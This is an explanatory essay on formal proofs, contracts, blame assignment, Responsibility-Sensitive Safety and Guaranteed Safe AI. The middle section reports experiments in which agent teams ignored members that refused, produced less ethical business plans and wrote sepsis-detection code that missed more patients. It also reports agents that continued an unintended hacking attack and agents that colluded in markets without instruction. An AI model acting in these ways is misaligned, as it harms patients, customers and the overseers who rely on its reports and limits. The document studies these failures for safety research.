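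One can easily prove that this software always chooses the area with the most recorded crime. Proving that it chooses the area with the most actual crime requires assuming that the records reflect where crime happens, and the software's own decisions undermine that assumption.

People also adapt. Dalrymple and colleagues note that drivers who get used to self-driving cars may become more aggressive around them. A model of traffic from the first year could then be wrong by the third, even if the car has not changed.

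### The running system differs from the one in the proof

Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Etcd keeps those copies consistent using a published method called Raft. Claude returned more or less the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. The model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code, so a theorem about it could hold for Raft but not for etcd.

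A model of a similar system, ZooKeeper, kept old votes that the real code overwrites. When leading AI models wrote such descriptions, the results scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a model by fixed rules, because correcting a faulty rule corrects every translation that uses it. An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results, although this is testing again. The Signal proofs avoided most mismatches between model and code because they were about the compiled program.

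A proof about the compiled program still assumes that the hardware works. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In the RowHammer attack, for example, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in a neighbouring row. In the invoice example, *approved* is 65,000 cents, and one flipped bit could raise it by 1,048,576 cents, or $10,485.76. The check would still compare the two numbers correctly, but it would allow payments that no manager approved.

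Anyone relying on a proof must also know that it applies to the system they are using. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, asks how the buyer of a machine could know that its circuits match the proof and contain no back door. The user of an online chatbot can't inspect the system at all. Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on AI verification, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a particular system. She agrees, however, that people would also need to trust the hardware. The problem is manageable for the company in the invoice example, which can compare the program on its own server with the one in the proof.

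### Agents that cause harm together

Companies increasingly deploy agents in teams. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups running on the same model. The 12 tasks set business goals against ethics. Two were software tasks, including a version of the sepsis task. In the other ten, a client asked a consultancy for a business plan, and each request drew on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted to grow, and in the real case a lender had pursued growth through discriminatory lending.

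Either one agent wrote the plan, or a group of agents playing managers, specialists and interns worked on it by email. A language model then graded each plan for business value and for agreement with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave. With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups' plans scored higher on business value but 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

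Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals received a perfect ethics score. With refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who assessed 74 plans blind also found a gap.

The groups' emails show that when some agents declined to take part, the others stopped writing to them and carried on. This explains why the groups refused less, since a refusal that would have ended the task for a single agent only removed one participant from the group.

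Srinivasan and colleagues looked for causes and remedies. In their sepsis experiment, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, and they ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. This table gives the difference between teams and single agents in the share of sepsis cases that their programs caught:

| Model | Team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 59 percentage points lower |
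| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 5 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point lower |

The test set had 28 sepsis patients, so a gap of 59 points means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of them. More capable models had larger gaps on this task, but not as a general pattern. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another, so a company cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent.

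Much of the gap came from *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program, were less likely to test the whole program on patients, and were more likely to ignore or explain away a problem they found. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety. On the sepsis task, only one arrangement worked reliably across the models. The manager wrote a safety document, and one agent had both the job of making the whole program safe and permission to change any file.

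Großmann cites a similar case from outside the laboratory, a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. According to an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, the agents recognised that the attack was not intended. One of them wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

The agents in both experiments had been trained to behave well, but nobody had proved that they were aligned. The results are good evidence that the effects of training on one agent can fail to carry over to a group. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because the tasks forced a choice between safety and business. Whether a proof of one agent's alignment carries over to a group is a mathematical question.

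### When guarantees about the parts combine

Suppose two invoice agents share a bank account that holds $1,000, and each has a proved spending limit of $650. Both agents can obey their limits and together overspend the account by $300. The proofs are still correct, but they guarantee only a combined limit of $1,300. If the company lowers the limits to $600 and $400, and nobody else can spend from the account, the two proved limits together guarantee that total spending stays within $1,000.

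Guarantees about parts combine into one about the whole under three conditions:

- The property of the whole follows logically from the properties of the parts.
- Whatever each part assumes about the others, the others guarantee.
- The parts cannot affect one another in ways that the models leave out, such as two checks reading the same total at once.

The second condition calls for contracts, each pairing an assumption with a guarantee, and these can be circular. Suppose agent A guarantees to approve only genuine invoices if B does, and B guarantees the same if A does. If both approve a forgery, neither breaks its contract, because each one's assumption is false. Circular contracts are harmless if each agent's assumption covers only what the other did earlier. For example, A could guarantee that its approvals today are genuine if all of B's were genuine through yesterday, and B could guarantee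 the same in terms of A's. If both start with a clean record and keep these contracts, it follows by induction that all their later approvals are genuine.

Bounds on the probability of failure can be added without assuming that the failures are independent, but multiplying them requires that assumption. If each of nine agents fails with probability at most 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one fails is at most 9 in 1,000, whether or not the failures are related. If two checkers each miss one forgery in 1,000, both miss the same one once in a million only if their errors are independent. Two copies of one language model may miss exactly the same forgeries, in which case the second copy catches none that the first missed.

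In the sepsis experiment, proving that each of the eight pieces of code did its own job would not have established a limit on the number of missed patients. Somebody would also have had to state that limit for the whole program and show that it followed from the eight pieces doing their jobs. The agent in charge of safety did this informally.

Some properties of a group are hard to divide into rules for individual agents. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites market experiments in which language-model agents divided products among themselves or reduced competition without any instruction to collude. Each agent pursued profit, as it had been asked to. No natural rule about a single seller guarantees that prices stay competitive, so the paper proposes governing the group through monitoring, rewards and sanctions.

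Großmann concludes that alignment "does not compose" and has to be established again at every level. This is a sound warning against assuming that alignment carries over from one level to the next, but it is too strong for precise properties designed to fit together, such as spending limits, which do combine.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed *Guaranteed Safe AI* in 2024 as a general way to obtain safety guarantees for powerful systems. It has three components:

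- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check.

Some designs release an output only after the verifier has approved it. The AI system can then remain a black box, like the language model in the invoice example. The ambition to model power grids, traffic or the effects of a medicine, as well as ledgers, is new.

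Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Ordinary testing is level 1 or 2, and a sound bound on the probability of failure is level 9. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read.

The bound has to allow for errors in the world model. If, at every step, the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe in the real world for n steps with probability at least

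> (1 − ε)^n

If the chance of failure at each step, ε, is one in a million, the chance of no failure is 99.9% over 1,000 steps but only about 37% over a million. Ammann therefore suggests proving safety over short periods and renewing the proof before each period ends.

A world model can also be true without being exact. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. Ammann calls this a *sound overapproximation*. The model allows for everything that can happen, and perhaps for much that can't, so if every outcome it allows is safe, the real outcome is safe too.

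It is hard to make the model broad enough to be true but narrow enough to be useful. Suppose a self-driving car's model allows for pedestrians moving in any direction at any speed a person can run. The model will rarely be wrong about pedestrians, but the car may have to drive very slowly past every pavement. A model that allowed for anything would always be true, but no action could be proved safe in it.

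The proposal also includes a monitor that compares what happens with what the model allows, and a simpler backup system that takes over if they differ. In one design, the main system needs a proof only that, for the next two steps, it will stay where the backup can still recover. The guarantee holds only while the proof's assumptions do, so it makes sense to monitor them. A commenter on Ammann's post overlooked this in calling monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

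### A small bound and a billion uses

If people use a system a billion times a day, a failure rate of one in a million means an average of 1,000 failures a day, or 365,000 a year. To expect fewer than one failure a year, the rate would have to be below one in 365 billion. Testing could support such a claim only with more than a trillion runs without a failure, which is a strong reason to want a proof.

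A proof cannot guarantee a total risk lower than the probability that its assumptions are false. The probability of harm is at most the probability of harm when the assumptions hold, plus the probability that they don't. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an important assumption is false, improving the proved bound from one in a million to one in a billion barely lowers the bound on total risk.

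A million copies of an agent could also all fail on the same day if they depend on one false assumption. Großmann adds that agents able to copy themselves could spread a failure, and that competition may favour systems that perform well at the expense of alignment.

A thousand failures a day might be acceptable if they are misfiled invoices, but not if they are wrong drug doses. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want society to set a yearly limit on the number of harmful events at each level of severity, with lower limits for more severe harm.

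### Which objections apply to every proof?

Dickson's most general objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof did not cover the physical landing or a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

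This objection applies to every proof about a deployed system, including the invoice proof. It limits what the proof establishes, but the proof is still useful, since saving one mission in ten is worth a great deal. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing an assumption down doesn't make it more likely to be true, but it lets other people check it.

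Every proof also raises the question of whether it applies to the particular machine in use. This is a small problem for a program on the company's own server, but a serious one for a remote service or a machine from an untrusted factory.

Dickson's other objections apply mainly to ambitious proofs. For machines that make DNA, for example, Dickson argues that proving a new sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body would also require measuring its starting state, which nobody could do.

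In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proofs about biology would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", as well as quantum chemistry. Ammann replies that a much narrower check would be enough. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could test whether any of its proteins can help it enter a human cell through the proteins on the cell's surface. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, but a sound method is allowed to err in that direction.

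The narrower check would be far easier than simulating a body, if the biology could support it, but this is partly because it changes the specification. Dickson also mentioned sequences that someone inserts directly into a cell's DNA, which don't need a protein to get in. A machine that provably never makes an infectious virus could therefore still make something else dangerous.

Dickson also accuses the proponents of promising a 0% failure rate, which is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues. Martinez Suñe pointed out in a reply that they explicitly allow for bounds on probability. But a bound is useful only if somebody can calculate a trustworthy one. In another comment on Ammann's post, a reader asks how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann does not think the approach suits chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Critics and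 proponents therefore largely agree that nobody can yet prove a chatbot harmless.

Dickson's prediction that major help from AI would come only with superintelligence, if at all, has turned out to be partly wrong. In 2026 AI systems wrote millions of lines of proof about widely used software, and software security is one of the main AI risks. But Dickson expected AI to help with proofs and doubted it would help as much with models and specifications. The 46% score for agreement with real code suggests this doubt was reasonable.

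In reply to Guaranteed Safe AI, Großmann argues that its guarantees depend on the specification and on a sufficiently accurate world model, which is a lot to assume in an open and changing environment. Every proof depends on such assumptions, but a proof about a society has to assume far more than a proof about a ledger.

Großmann argues more broadly that even perfectly aligned systems would not make society safe. AI can make public comments or legal filings so easy to write that institutions built for human volumes can't cope, even if every document is acceptable. This is a strong objection to the idea that solving alignment would make everything else safe, but not to a proof that an agent stays within its budget, since that proof was never meant to protect institutions. Großmann wants continuous monitoring and more resilient institutions, and nothing in Guaranteed Safe AI conflicts with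 either.

### Where the research programme stands in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. It began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. Dalrymple designed it to show that powerful AI could run critical systems under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building agreement that such AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

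The programme has since dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the plan's £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

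Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new plan in May 2026. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* programme thesis, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

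ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to the critics. Still, the funding has moved to the area where the objections are weakest, since a model of a program, unlike one of a power grid, can be almost exact. Energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials remain later goals, and the earlier projects on physical systems are continuing to their planned end.

The new plan also treats two of the failures described above as open research problems. Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. Part of the programme is therefore developing ways for people to examine them, such as generating surprising cases that a specification would allow. Another part is research into how a regulator or customer who did not produce a proof can know that it describes the system they are using.

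## How can a proof show who broke a rule?

If a proved property fails in the real world, the proof can still help investigators, because the failure means that either an assumption was false or the running system differed from the model.

This narrows the search if each condition has an owner, a party whose job is to keep it true. The assumptions in the invoice example already have owners, so after an overspend, investigators need to check only those few parties. Investigators can ignore the language model's choices, because the proof holds whatever the model proposes.

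The theorem shows only that some condition failed. Investigators need other evidence, such as the bank's log, to find out which, so an assumption that nobody can check afterwards is of little use in investigating a harm. Several conditions may have failed at once, and some of those failures may have made no difference. Some conditions, such as the absence of lightning, are nobody's responsibility. The assumptions may also be false even if nothing has gone wrong. For example, a company that has never overspent may still have a second set of bank credentials that the agent could use tomorrow.

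### Contracts between parts of a program

Some programming languages have long automated this kind of reasoning. They let programmers attach contracts to parts of a program, each pairing an assumption with a guarantee, and check them while the program runs. *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002) gives the example of a function that accepts only whole numbers above 9 and must return a whole number from 0 to 99. If another part of the program calls the function with 5, the error message names the caller. If the caller sends 12 and the function returns 150, the message names the function. Programmers call this *blame*, but the term doesn't imply moral or legal responsibility.

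Blame is harder to assign when one function receives another, much as an AI agent receives a tool. In Findler and Felleisen's example, a function g receives a function f under this contract:

> (above 9 → 0 to 99) → 0 to 99

The part in brackets allows g to call f only with numbers above 9, and f must then return a number from 0 to 99. The last part concerns g's own result. No algorithm can determine in general whether f will always return a number in the required range, for the reasons behind Rice's theorem. The contract system therefore waits until g calls f, then checks the number g passes and the number f returns.

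If g calls f with 0, g is to blame. If g calls f with 10 and f returns −10, g's caller is to blame, because it supplied f. Findler and Felleisen's general rule is to count how many arrows each condition is to the left of. If the count is even, g is responsible for the condition, and if it is odd, g's caller is. So g is responsible for "above 9", which is to the left of both arrows, and for the range of its own result, which is to the left of none. Its caller is responsible for the range of f's result, which is to the left of one.

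An agent's developer and the supplier of its tool could divide their duties in the same way. The developer would be responsible for what the agent sends to the tool, and the supplier for what the tool sends back.

The program may also store f and call it much later, so the error appears far from its origin. The contract system therefore has to record the parties to the contract as well as where it failed. Some systems also enforce time limits. If g passes f to a third program, which calls f after the permitted period, the system assigns blame to g for passing f on, even though g took no part in the late call.

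A *type* is a label, such as "whole number", that determines which values a piece of code allows, and a more precise type allows fewer. Some programs combine precisely typed code with less precisely typed code. In *Well-typed programs can't be blamed*, Wadler and Findler (2009) prove that if a value fails a check where the two meet, the blame always falls on the less precisely typed side.

For example, suppose a programmer has a function that subtracts 2 from any whole number, and declares that it turns non-negative numbers into non-negative numbers. The function returns 1 when given 3, but −1 when given 1. In the second case the function is at fault, because the caller sent a permitted number.

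A proof about one component can therefore clear it of blame when something goes wrong at its boundary, but only for errors that its types rule out. A function that must return a non-negative price can satisfy its type and still return the wrong price.

### When the blame falls on the wrong party

A programmer wants to find the bug, and the component that gets the blame may not contain it. Lazarek, King and colleagues (2020), in *Does Blame Shifting Work?*, describe a program that lists prime numbers. It has three components:

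- *Sift* removes the multiples of a given number from a list.
- *Sieve* uses sift repeatedly, once for each prime it finds.
- *Primes* is the finished list, with a contract that allows only prime numbers.

The researchers planted a bug in `sift` that made the finished list begin with 2 and 4. The contract system blamed `primes`, because only the contract on `primes` was strict enough to exclude 4. The blame moved to `sieve` when the researchers put an exact contract on it, and to `sift` when they put one on `sift`.

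In tests on a collection of programs, this process found the faulty component in most cases. In others it failed because the programming language couldn't express the contract that would have exposed the bug.

Like primes, a business will take the blame for its supplier's mistakes if it promises its customers correct data but requires no promise from the supplier.

The contract itself can also be wrong. In an example from *Correct Blame for Contracts* (Dimoulas, Findler and colleagues, 2011), a contract allows other code to call a function f only with positive numbers. One part of the program supplies f, and another calls it with 42, so both keep to the contract. But the contract also includes a test that calls f with 0, breaking its own rule. An earlier contract system blamed the part that called f with 42.

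Dimoulas and colleagues treat the contract as a separate party that can be blamed. Under their principle, a system should blame a party only if that party controlled how the offending value reached the failed check. They prove that their system satisfies this principle and that the earlier system doesn't. This suggests that people investigating accidents outside a computer should also examine the work of whoever wrote the rules.

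### A mathematical duty of care

In tort law, the *duty of care* requires people to take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a mathematical version of this duty for traffic, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology.

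No set of rules can guarantee that a car will never be in an accident. On a motorway with other cars in front, behind and on both sides, the car in the middle can do nothing if the others close in. RSS therefore aims to guarantee that a car that follows the rules never *causes* an accident. It begins with five rules in everyday language:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
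3. Do not take the right of way unless others give it.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then define mathematically what each rule requires. For the first rule, they calculate how much room a car needs to stop in time.

The rear car needs enough room for the worst case that the rules allow. In this case, the front car suddenly brakes at the highest permitted rate, b_max. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and until then it speeds up at the highest permitted rate, a. It then brakes at the lowest permitted rate, b_min. The calculation has three steps:

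1. During the response time, the rear car travels v_r·ρ + ½aρ², where v_r is its initial speed. Its speed rises to v_r + aρ.
2. A car that brakes from speed v at a steady rate b stops after v²/(2b). The rear car therefore needs another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) to stop.
3. The front car, with initial speed v_f, stops after v_f²/(2b_max).

The safe distance is the rear car's total minus the front car's:

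> safe distance = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

The formula compares only the points where the two cars stop. This is enough because RSS assumes that b_max is greater than b_min. If the two cars ever have the same speed, the front car then slows down faster, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. So the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

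Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 1 second, the maximum acceleration is 3 m/s², and the braking rates are 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The rear car travels 21.5 metres and reaches 23 m/s before it brakes. It then needs 23²/8, or about 66.1 metres, to stop. The front car stops after 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 62.6 metres.

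This distance depends heavily on the chosen values. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes a response time of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s² from a study that used data on real driving, with the same braking rates. At 20 m/s, these values give a safe distance of 34 metres. If the front car's braking had no limit, the rear car would have to treat it as already standing still and, in the first example, stay 87.6 metres behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this option because traffic could not flow normally.

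### Why obeying the rules prevents collisions

The safe distance determines when a driver must act, through three definitions:

- A *dangerous situation* exists when two cars are too close both along the road and sideways. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are close along the road, but they are not in danger if they are far enough apart sideways.
- The *blame time* is the moment when the dangerous situation began. The paper also calls it the *danger threshold time*.
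- The *proper response* is what each car must do after the blame time. In a single lane, the rear car may accelerate at up to a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.

The theorem is that if all cars always make the proper response, no two cars ever collide. The proof is by induction, as in the invoice example. Cars don't collide while the gap is safe. When the gap stops being safe, the rear car still has just enough room for the worst case, so the proper response either restores a safe gap or stops the car before it hits anything. A stopped car must not start again until the gap is safe, and then the argument repeats.

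Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a car *responsible* for an accident if it did not make the proper response. The theorem implies that when all the cars can see each other, at least one of the two cars in any collision is responsible. Investigators who know the cars' positions and speeds over time can calculate the blame time and check what each car did after it.

Hasuo describes a simple backup controller, like those in Guaranteed Safe AI, that carries out the proper response whenever the safety condition is about to fail. Engineers then have to verify only this controller and the mechanism that switches to it, not the learned software that normally drives the car.

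### A crash from 63 metres

Suppose the same two cars are 63 metres apart, slightly more than the safe distance, and the front car's braking limit is still 8 m/s². The front car now brakes at 10 m/s². The rear car speeds up at 3 m/s² for one second, which the rules allow, and then brakes at 4 m/s².

The front car stops after 20²/20 = 20 metres instead of 25, so the rear car would have needed a gap of 67.6 metres. Its gap is 4.6 metres too short, and it hits the front car at about 6 m/s (22 km/h). The proof relied on nobody braking harder than 8 m/s². The front car broke that limit while the rear car kept to its own, so under RSS the front car is responsible, although the rear car ran into it.

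But the front car's braking and the rear car's permitted acceleration together caused the crash. If the rear car had kept a steady speed during its response time, it would have stopped 13 metres behind the front car. RSS identifies who broke a rule, but not how much each act contributed to the crash.

The front driver might also have braked hard to avoid a child. RSS makes no exception for this, since even its rule about avoiding crashes keeps emergency braking within the limit. A court might well make one. No driver is responsible for a comet, so if one had stopped the front car, as Hasuo imagines, nobody would have broken a rule.

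The result also depends on the maximum braking the rules assume for the front car. If they had set it at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance would have been 67.6 metres. A rear car that had been following at 63 metres for more than a second should then have been braking already, not speeding up. The rear car would therefore have been responsible for the crash, even though both cars moved in the same way.

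RSS can also assign blame more accurately than the common presumption that the rear driver is at fault. Suppose car B is driving ten metres ahead of car A in the next lane, at the same speed. They are too close along the road but safely apart sideways, so there is no danger. Then B starts to move into A's lane. The blame time is the moment when the sideways gap becomes unsafe, and B's proper response is to stop moving across. If B carries on and A hits it from behind, B is responsible.

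The fifth rule also requires car A to brake or steer away if it can do so without causing another crash. If it doesn't, it is responsible as well. Similarly, a green light does not entitle a driver to hit a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop.

### Accidents without a clear culprit

Hidden vehicles make responsibility harder to assign. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples, a yellow car follows a red car at a safe distance. A blue car is stopped further ahead, where the yellow car's sensors can't detect it. At the last moment, the red car swerves around it. The yellow car can't stop in time and has no room to swerve, so it hits the blue car.

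The yellow car followed the rules, which allow it to assume that the red car is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. Without this assumption, a driver would have to leave enough room to stop for an obstacle they can't see. At 30 m/s, that is about 45 metres even with very hard braking, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that people on motorways often leave much less. The red car broke the rules by getting too close to the blue car, but it didn't touch either car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the red car can be blamed for the accident between the other two.

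Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all cars follow the rules, including those for hidden objects, no collisions occur, even when some cars are hidden from others. A collision therefore means that somebody broke a rule, and in this case it was the driver of the red car. Investigators who examine only the two damaged cars would miss this, much as the contract system blamed the list of primes when the bug was in sift.

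Another difficulty is that cars receive information late. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, point out that the original rules give a car time to respond to danger but assume that it immediately knows every car's position and speed. In their version, each car relies on measurements that may be slightly out of date. They argue informally that cars using the original formula with such measurements can crash even if they all follow the rules, and they leave open how to fix this.

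Delays can also give two cars different blame times. Suppose the response time is 1 second. According to the front car's data, the danger began at 10.0 seconds, so the rear car had to brake by 11.0. According to the rear car's data, it began at 10.4, so the deadline was 11.4. If the rear car braked at 11.2, it was late according to the front car's data but on time according to its own.

Roohi and colleagues judge each car by its own blame time. This makes it easy to prove that a car which follows the rules is never responsible, because "responsible" means that the car broke them. It is harder to determine whether every accident then has at least one responsible party, and they pose this as an open problem. If some accidents have none, two cars could collide and each could show from its own records that it had followed the rules.

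They also found mistakes in the rules themselves. As they read the original version, a rear car that has fully stopped in a dangerous situation is not allowed to drive forward again, and a front car that has fully stopped may start again but must never slow down afterwards. No practical car could follow either rule, so the rules would be at fault if a car broke them.

RSS also considers cars in pairs, which makes its calculations fast. A car works out its proper response to each of the other cars separately and then obeys the strictest limit. But it therefore has no duty to prevent accidents between other cars. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, give the example of a driver who brakes repeatedly, so that the car behind has to brake too and is hit by a third car.

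Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated some of the rules into *deontic logic*, a logic of obligations and permissions. In this logic, a driver who can refrain from helping to cause an accident, and deliberately doesn't, has helped to cause it. They conclude that RSS allows a car to facilitate accidents between others. This is a fair criticism of the definition of responsibility, and the red car in the earlier example is a similar case. The criticism doesn't affect the theorem, which covers only traffic where everyone follows the rules.

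Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also found a problem when they translated the right-of-way rule. Its simplest formal version forbids a car to enter a junction unless everybody has given way. If a car slides into the junction on a wet road and cannot stop, it can meet this obligation only by making everybody else give way, which it has no power to do. They therefore reworded the rule. They left out the rules about limited visibility and avoidable crashes, which they considered too vague to formalise. The vagueness is in the everyday wording, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give mathematical definitions for both.

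### Has anyone proved that the rules are responsible?

Hasuo points out that RSS needs two different proofs. The first must show that a car that follows the mathematical rules avoids collisions if other drivers behave responsibly. The second must show that the car itself behaves responsibly, so that others can rely on it. Together, the proofs form a contract in which each driver assumes that the others will behave responsibly and guarantees the same in return.

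Hasuo proves the safety claim for a car that follows another in a single lane, but argues only informally for the responsibility claim and says that it is not a theorem "in a rigorous sense". The argument is that a car that never hits the one in front satisfies the first and fifth rules, and the other three don't apply on a single lane. This argument is convincing for such a simple case. To extend it to a busy junction, someone would first have to define precisely what "recklessly" means there, and people could reasonably disagree with the definition.

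To assign fault, investigators can calculate whether a car kept the safe distance and braked in time. But they can conclude that its driver, or the company behind it, acted responsibly only if they also accept that the mathematical rules capture responsible driving. The theorem about collisions only partly supports that assumption, because many different sets of rules would prevent collisions if everybody followed them, including a rule that all cars must stand still.

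Hasuo also reported in 2022 that people had written the existing proofs by hand, without checking them by computer, and that each type of traffic situation needed its own rule and proof. AI systems that can write millions of lines of checked proof could now make much of this work easier, but they can't settle how careful drivers ought to be.

These proofs also do not cover errors in what a car perceives. If its sensors report a gap of 63 metres when the real gap is 55, the car may follow every rule for a 63-metre gap and still crash. As with the BDI agents that act on wrong beliefs, the fault would then lie outside the decision, in this case in the sensors.

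### Who should set the limits?

One objection to RSS is that its rules were written by a company with an interest in the outcome, Mobileye, whose own technology is used in cars that others might judge by those rules. Hasuo notes that manufacturers risk large and unpredictable liabilities because nobody has defined where their responsibility ends. RSS offers them a definition under which a car that follows the rules is not responsible.

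The theorem gives some protection against abuse because, as long as it holds, nobody can write the rules so that neither car is responsible for an ordinary two-car crash. But the choice of limits can still move responsibility from one party to the other, as in the crash from 63 metres. A low limit on braking lets cars follow more closely and makes the front driver responsible for any harder braking. A company whose cars usually follow human drivers would benefit from such a limit.

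Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the limits involve a trade-off. If the rules assume that the car in front may brake very hard, the assumption will rarely be wrong, but cars will have to leave large gaps. The researchers therefore want regulators to set the limits, which they suggest could differ between human drivers and automated cars, or between dry and icy roads.

Hasuo reports that advocates have often proposed RSS in work on industry standards, particularly IEEE 2846. The IEEE, a professional body that publishes engineering standards, released that standard in 2022 to cover the assumptions about other road users in a vehicle's safety model. An open standard answers part of the objection, because competitors and critics can dispute the assumptions before an accident, when nobody knows which side they will be on.

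Mobileye's researchers chose where the limits go in the formula. They also chose to define responsibility only between pairs of cars that collide, so no value for braking or response time would make the red car responsible for the crash it drove away from. To change that, a regulator would have to rewrite the definition of responsibility as well as set the numbers.

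## How is each party's share in a harm measured?

In the crash from 63 metres, the front car broke the rule, but the rear car's permitted acceleration also helped cause the collision. To measure how much each party contributed, investigators need a model of what would have happened if one party had acted differently. Researchers have proposed several measures based on such models. These measures quantify different things, and only some produce shares that add up to the whole harm.

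### Causes in a structural model

In a *structural causal model*, some variables have given values, and each of the others has an equation that determines its value. To answer a counterfactual question, investigators replace one variable's equation with a fixed value and recalculate everything that depends on it.

*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) gives the example of a car that a human driver and an automatic assistant control together. An attentive driver brakes for an obstacle, and the assistant brakes when a detector signals one. The car crashes if there is an obstacle and neither the driver nor the assistant brakes.

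Suppose there is an obstacle, the driver is distracted, and the assistant stops the car. If investigators set the detector to "no signal" and leave the other equations unchanged, nobody brakes and the car crashes. The signal was therefore a *but-for cause* of the safe outcome, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it.

The but-for test fails when there is a backup cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so her throw is not a but-for cause even though it broke the bottle.

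Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of *actual causation* that handles such cases. In Halpern's version from 2016, an act is a cause of an outcome under three conditions:

- The act and the outcome both happened.
- If the act had been different, and some set of other variables had kept the values they actually had, the outcome would not have happened.
- No smaller part of the act meets the second condition.

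Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's never hits it. If investigators hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever he does.

This result depends on which variables the model contains. A model that includes who threw but not whose rock hit cannot distinguish Suzy from Billy.

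### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn causation into a number. They use an older version of the definition, which also lets investigators change other variables from their actual values, within limits. The *degree of responsibility* of an act that caused an outcome is

> 1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on this act alone. An act that is not a cause has degree 0.

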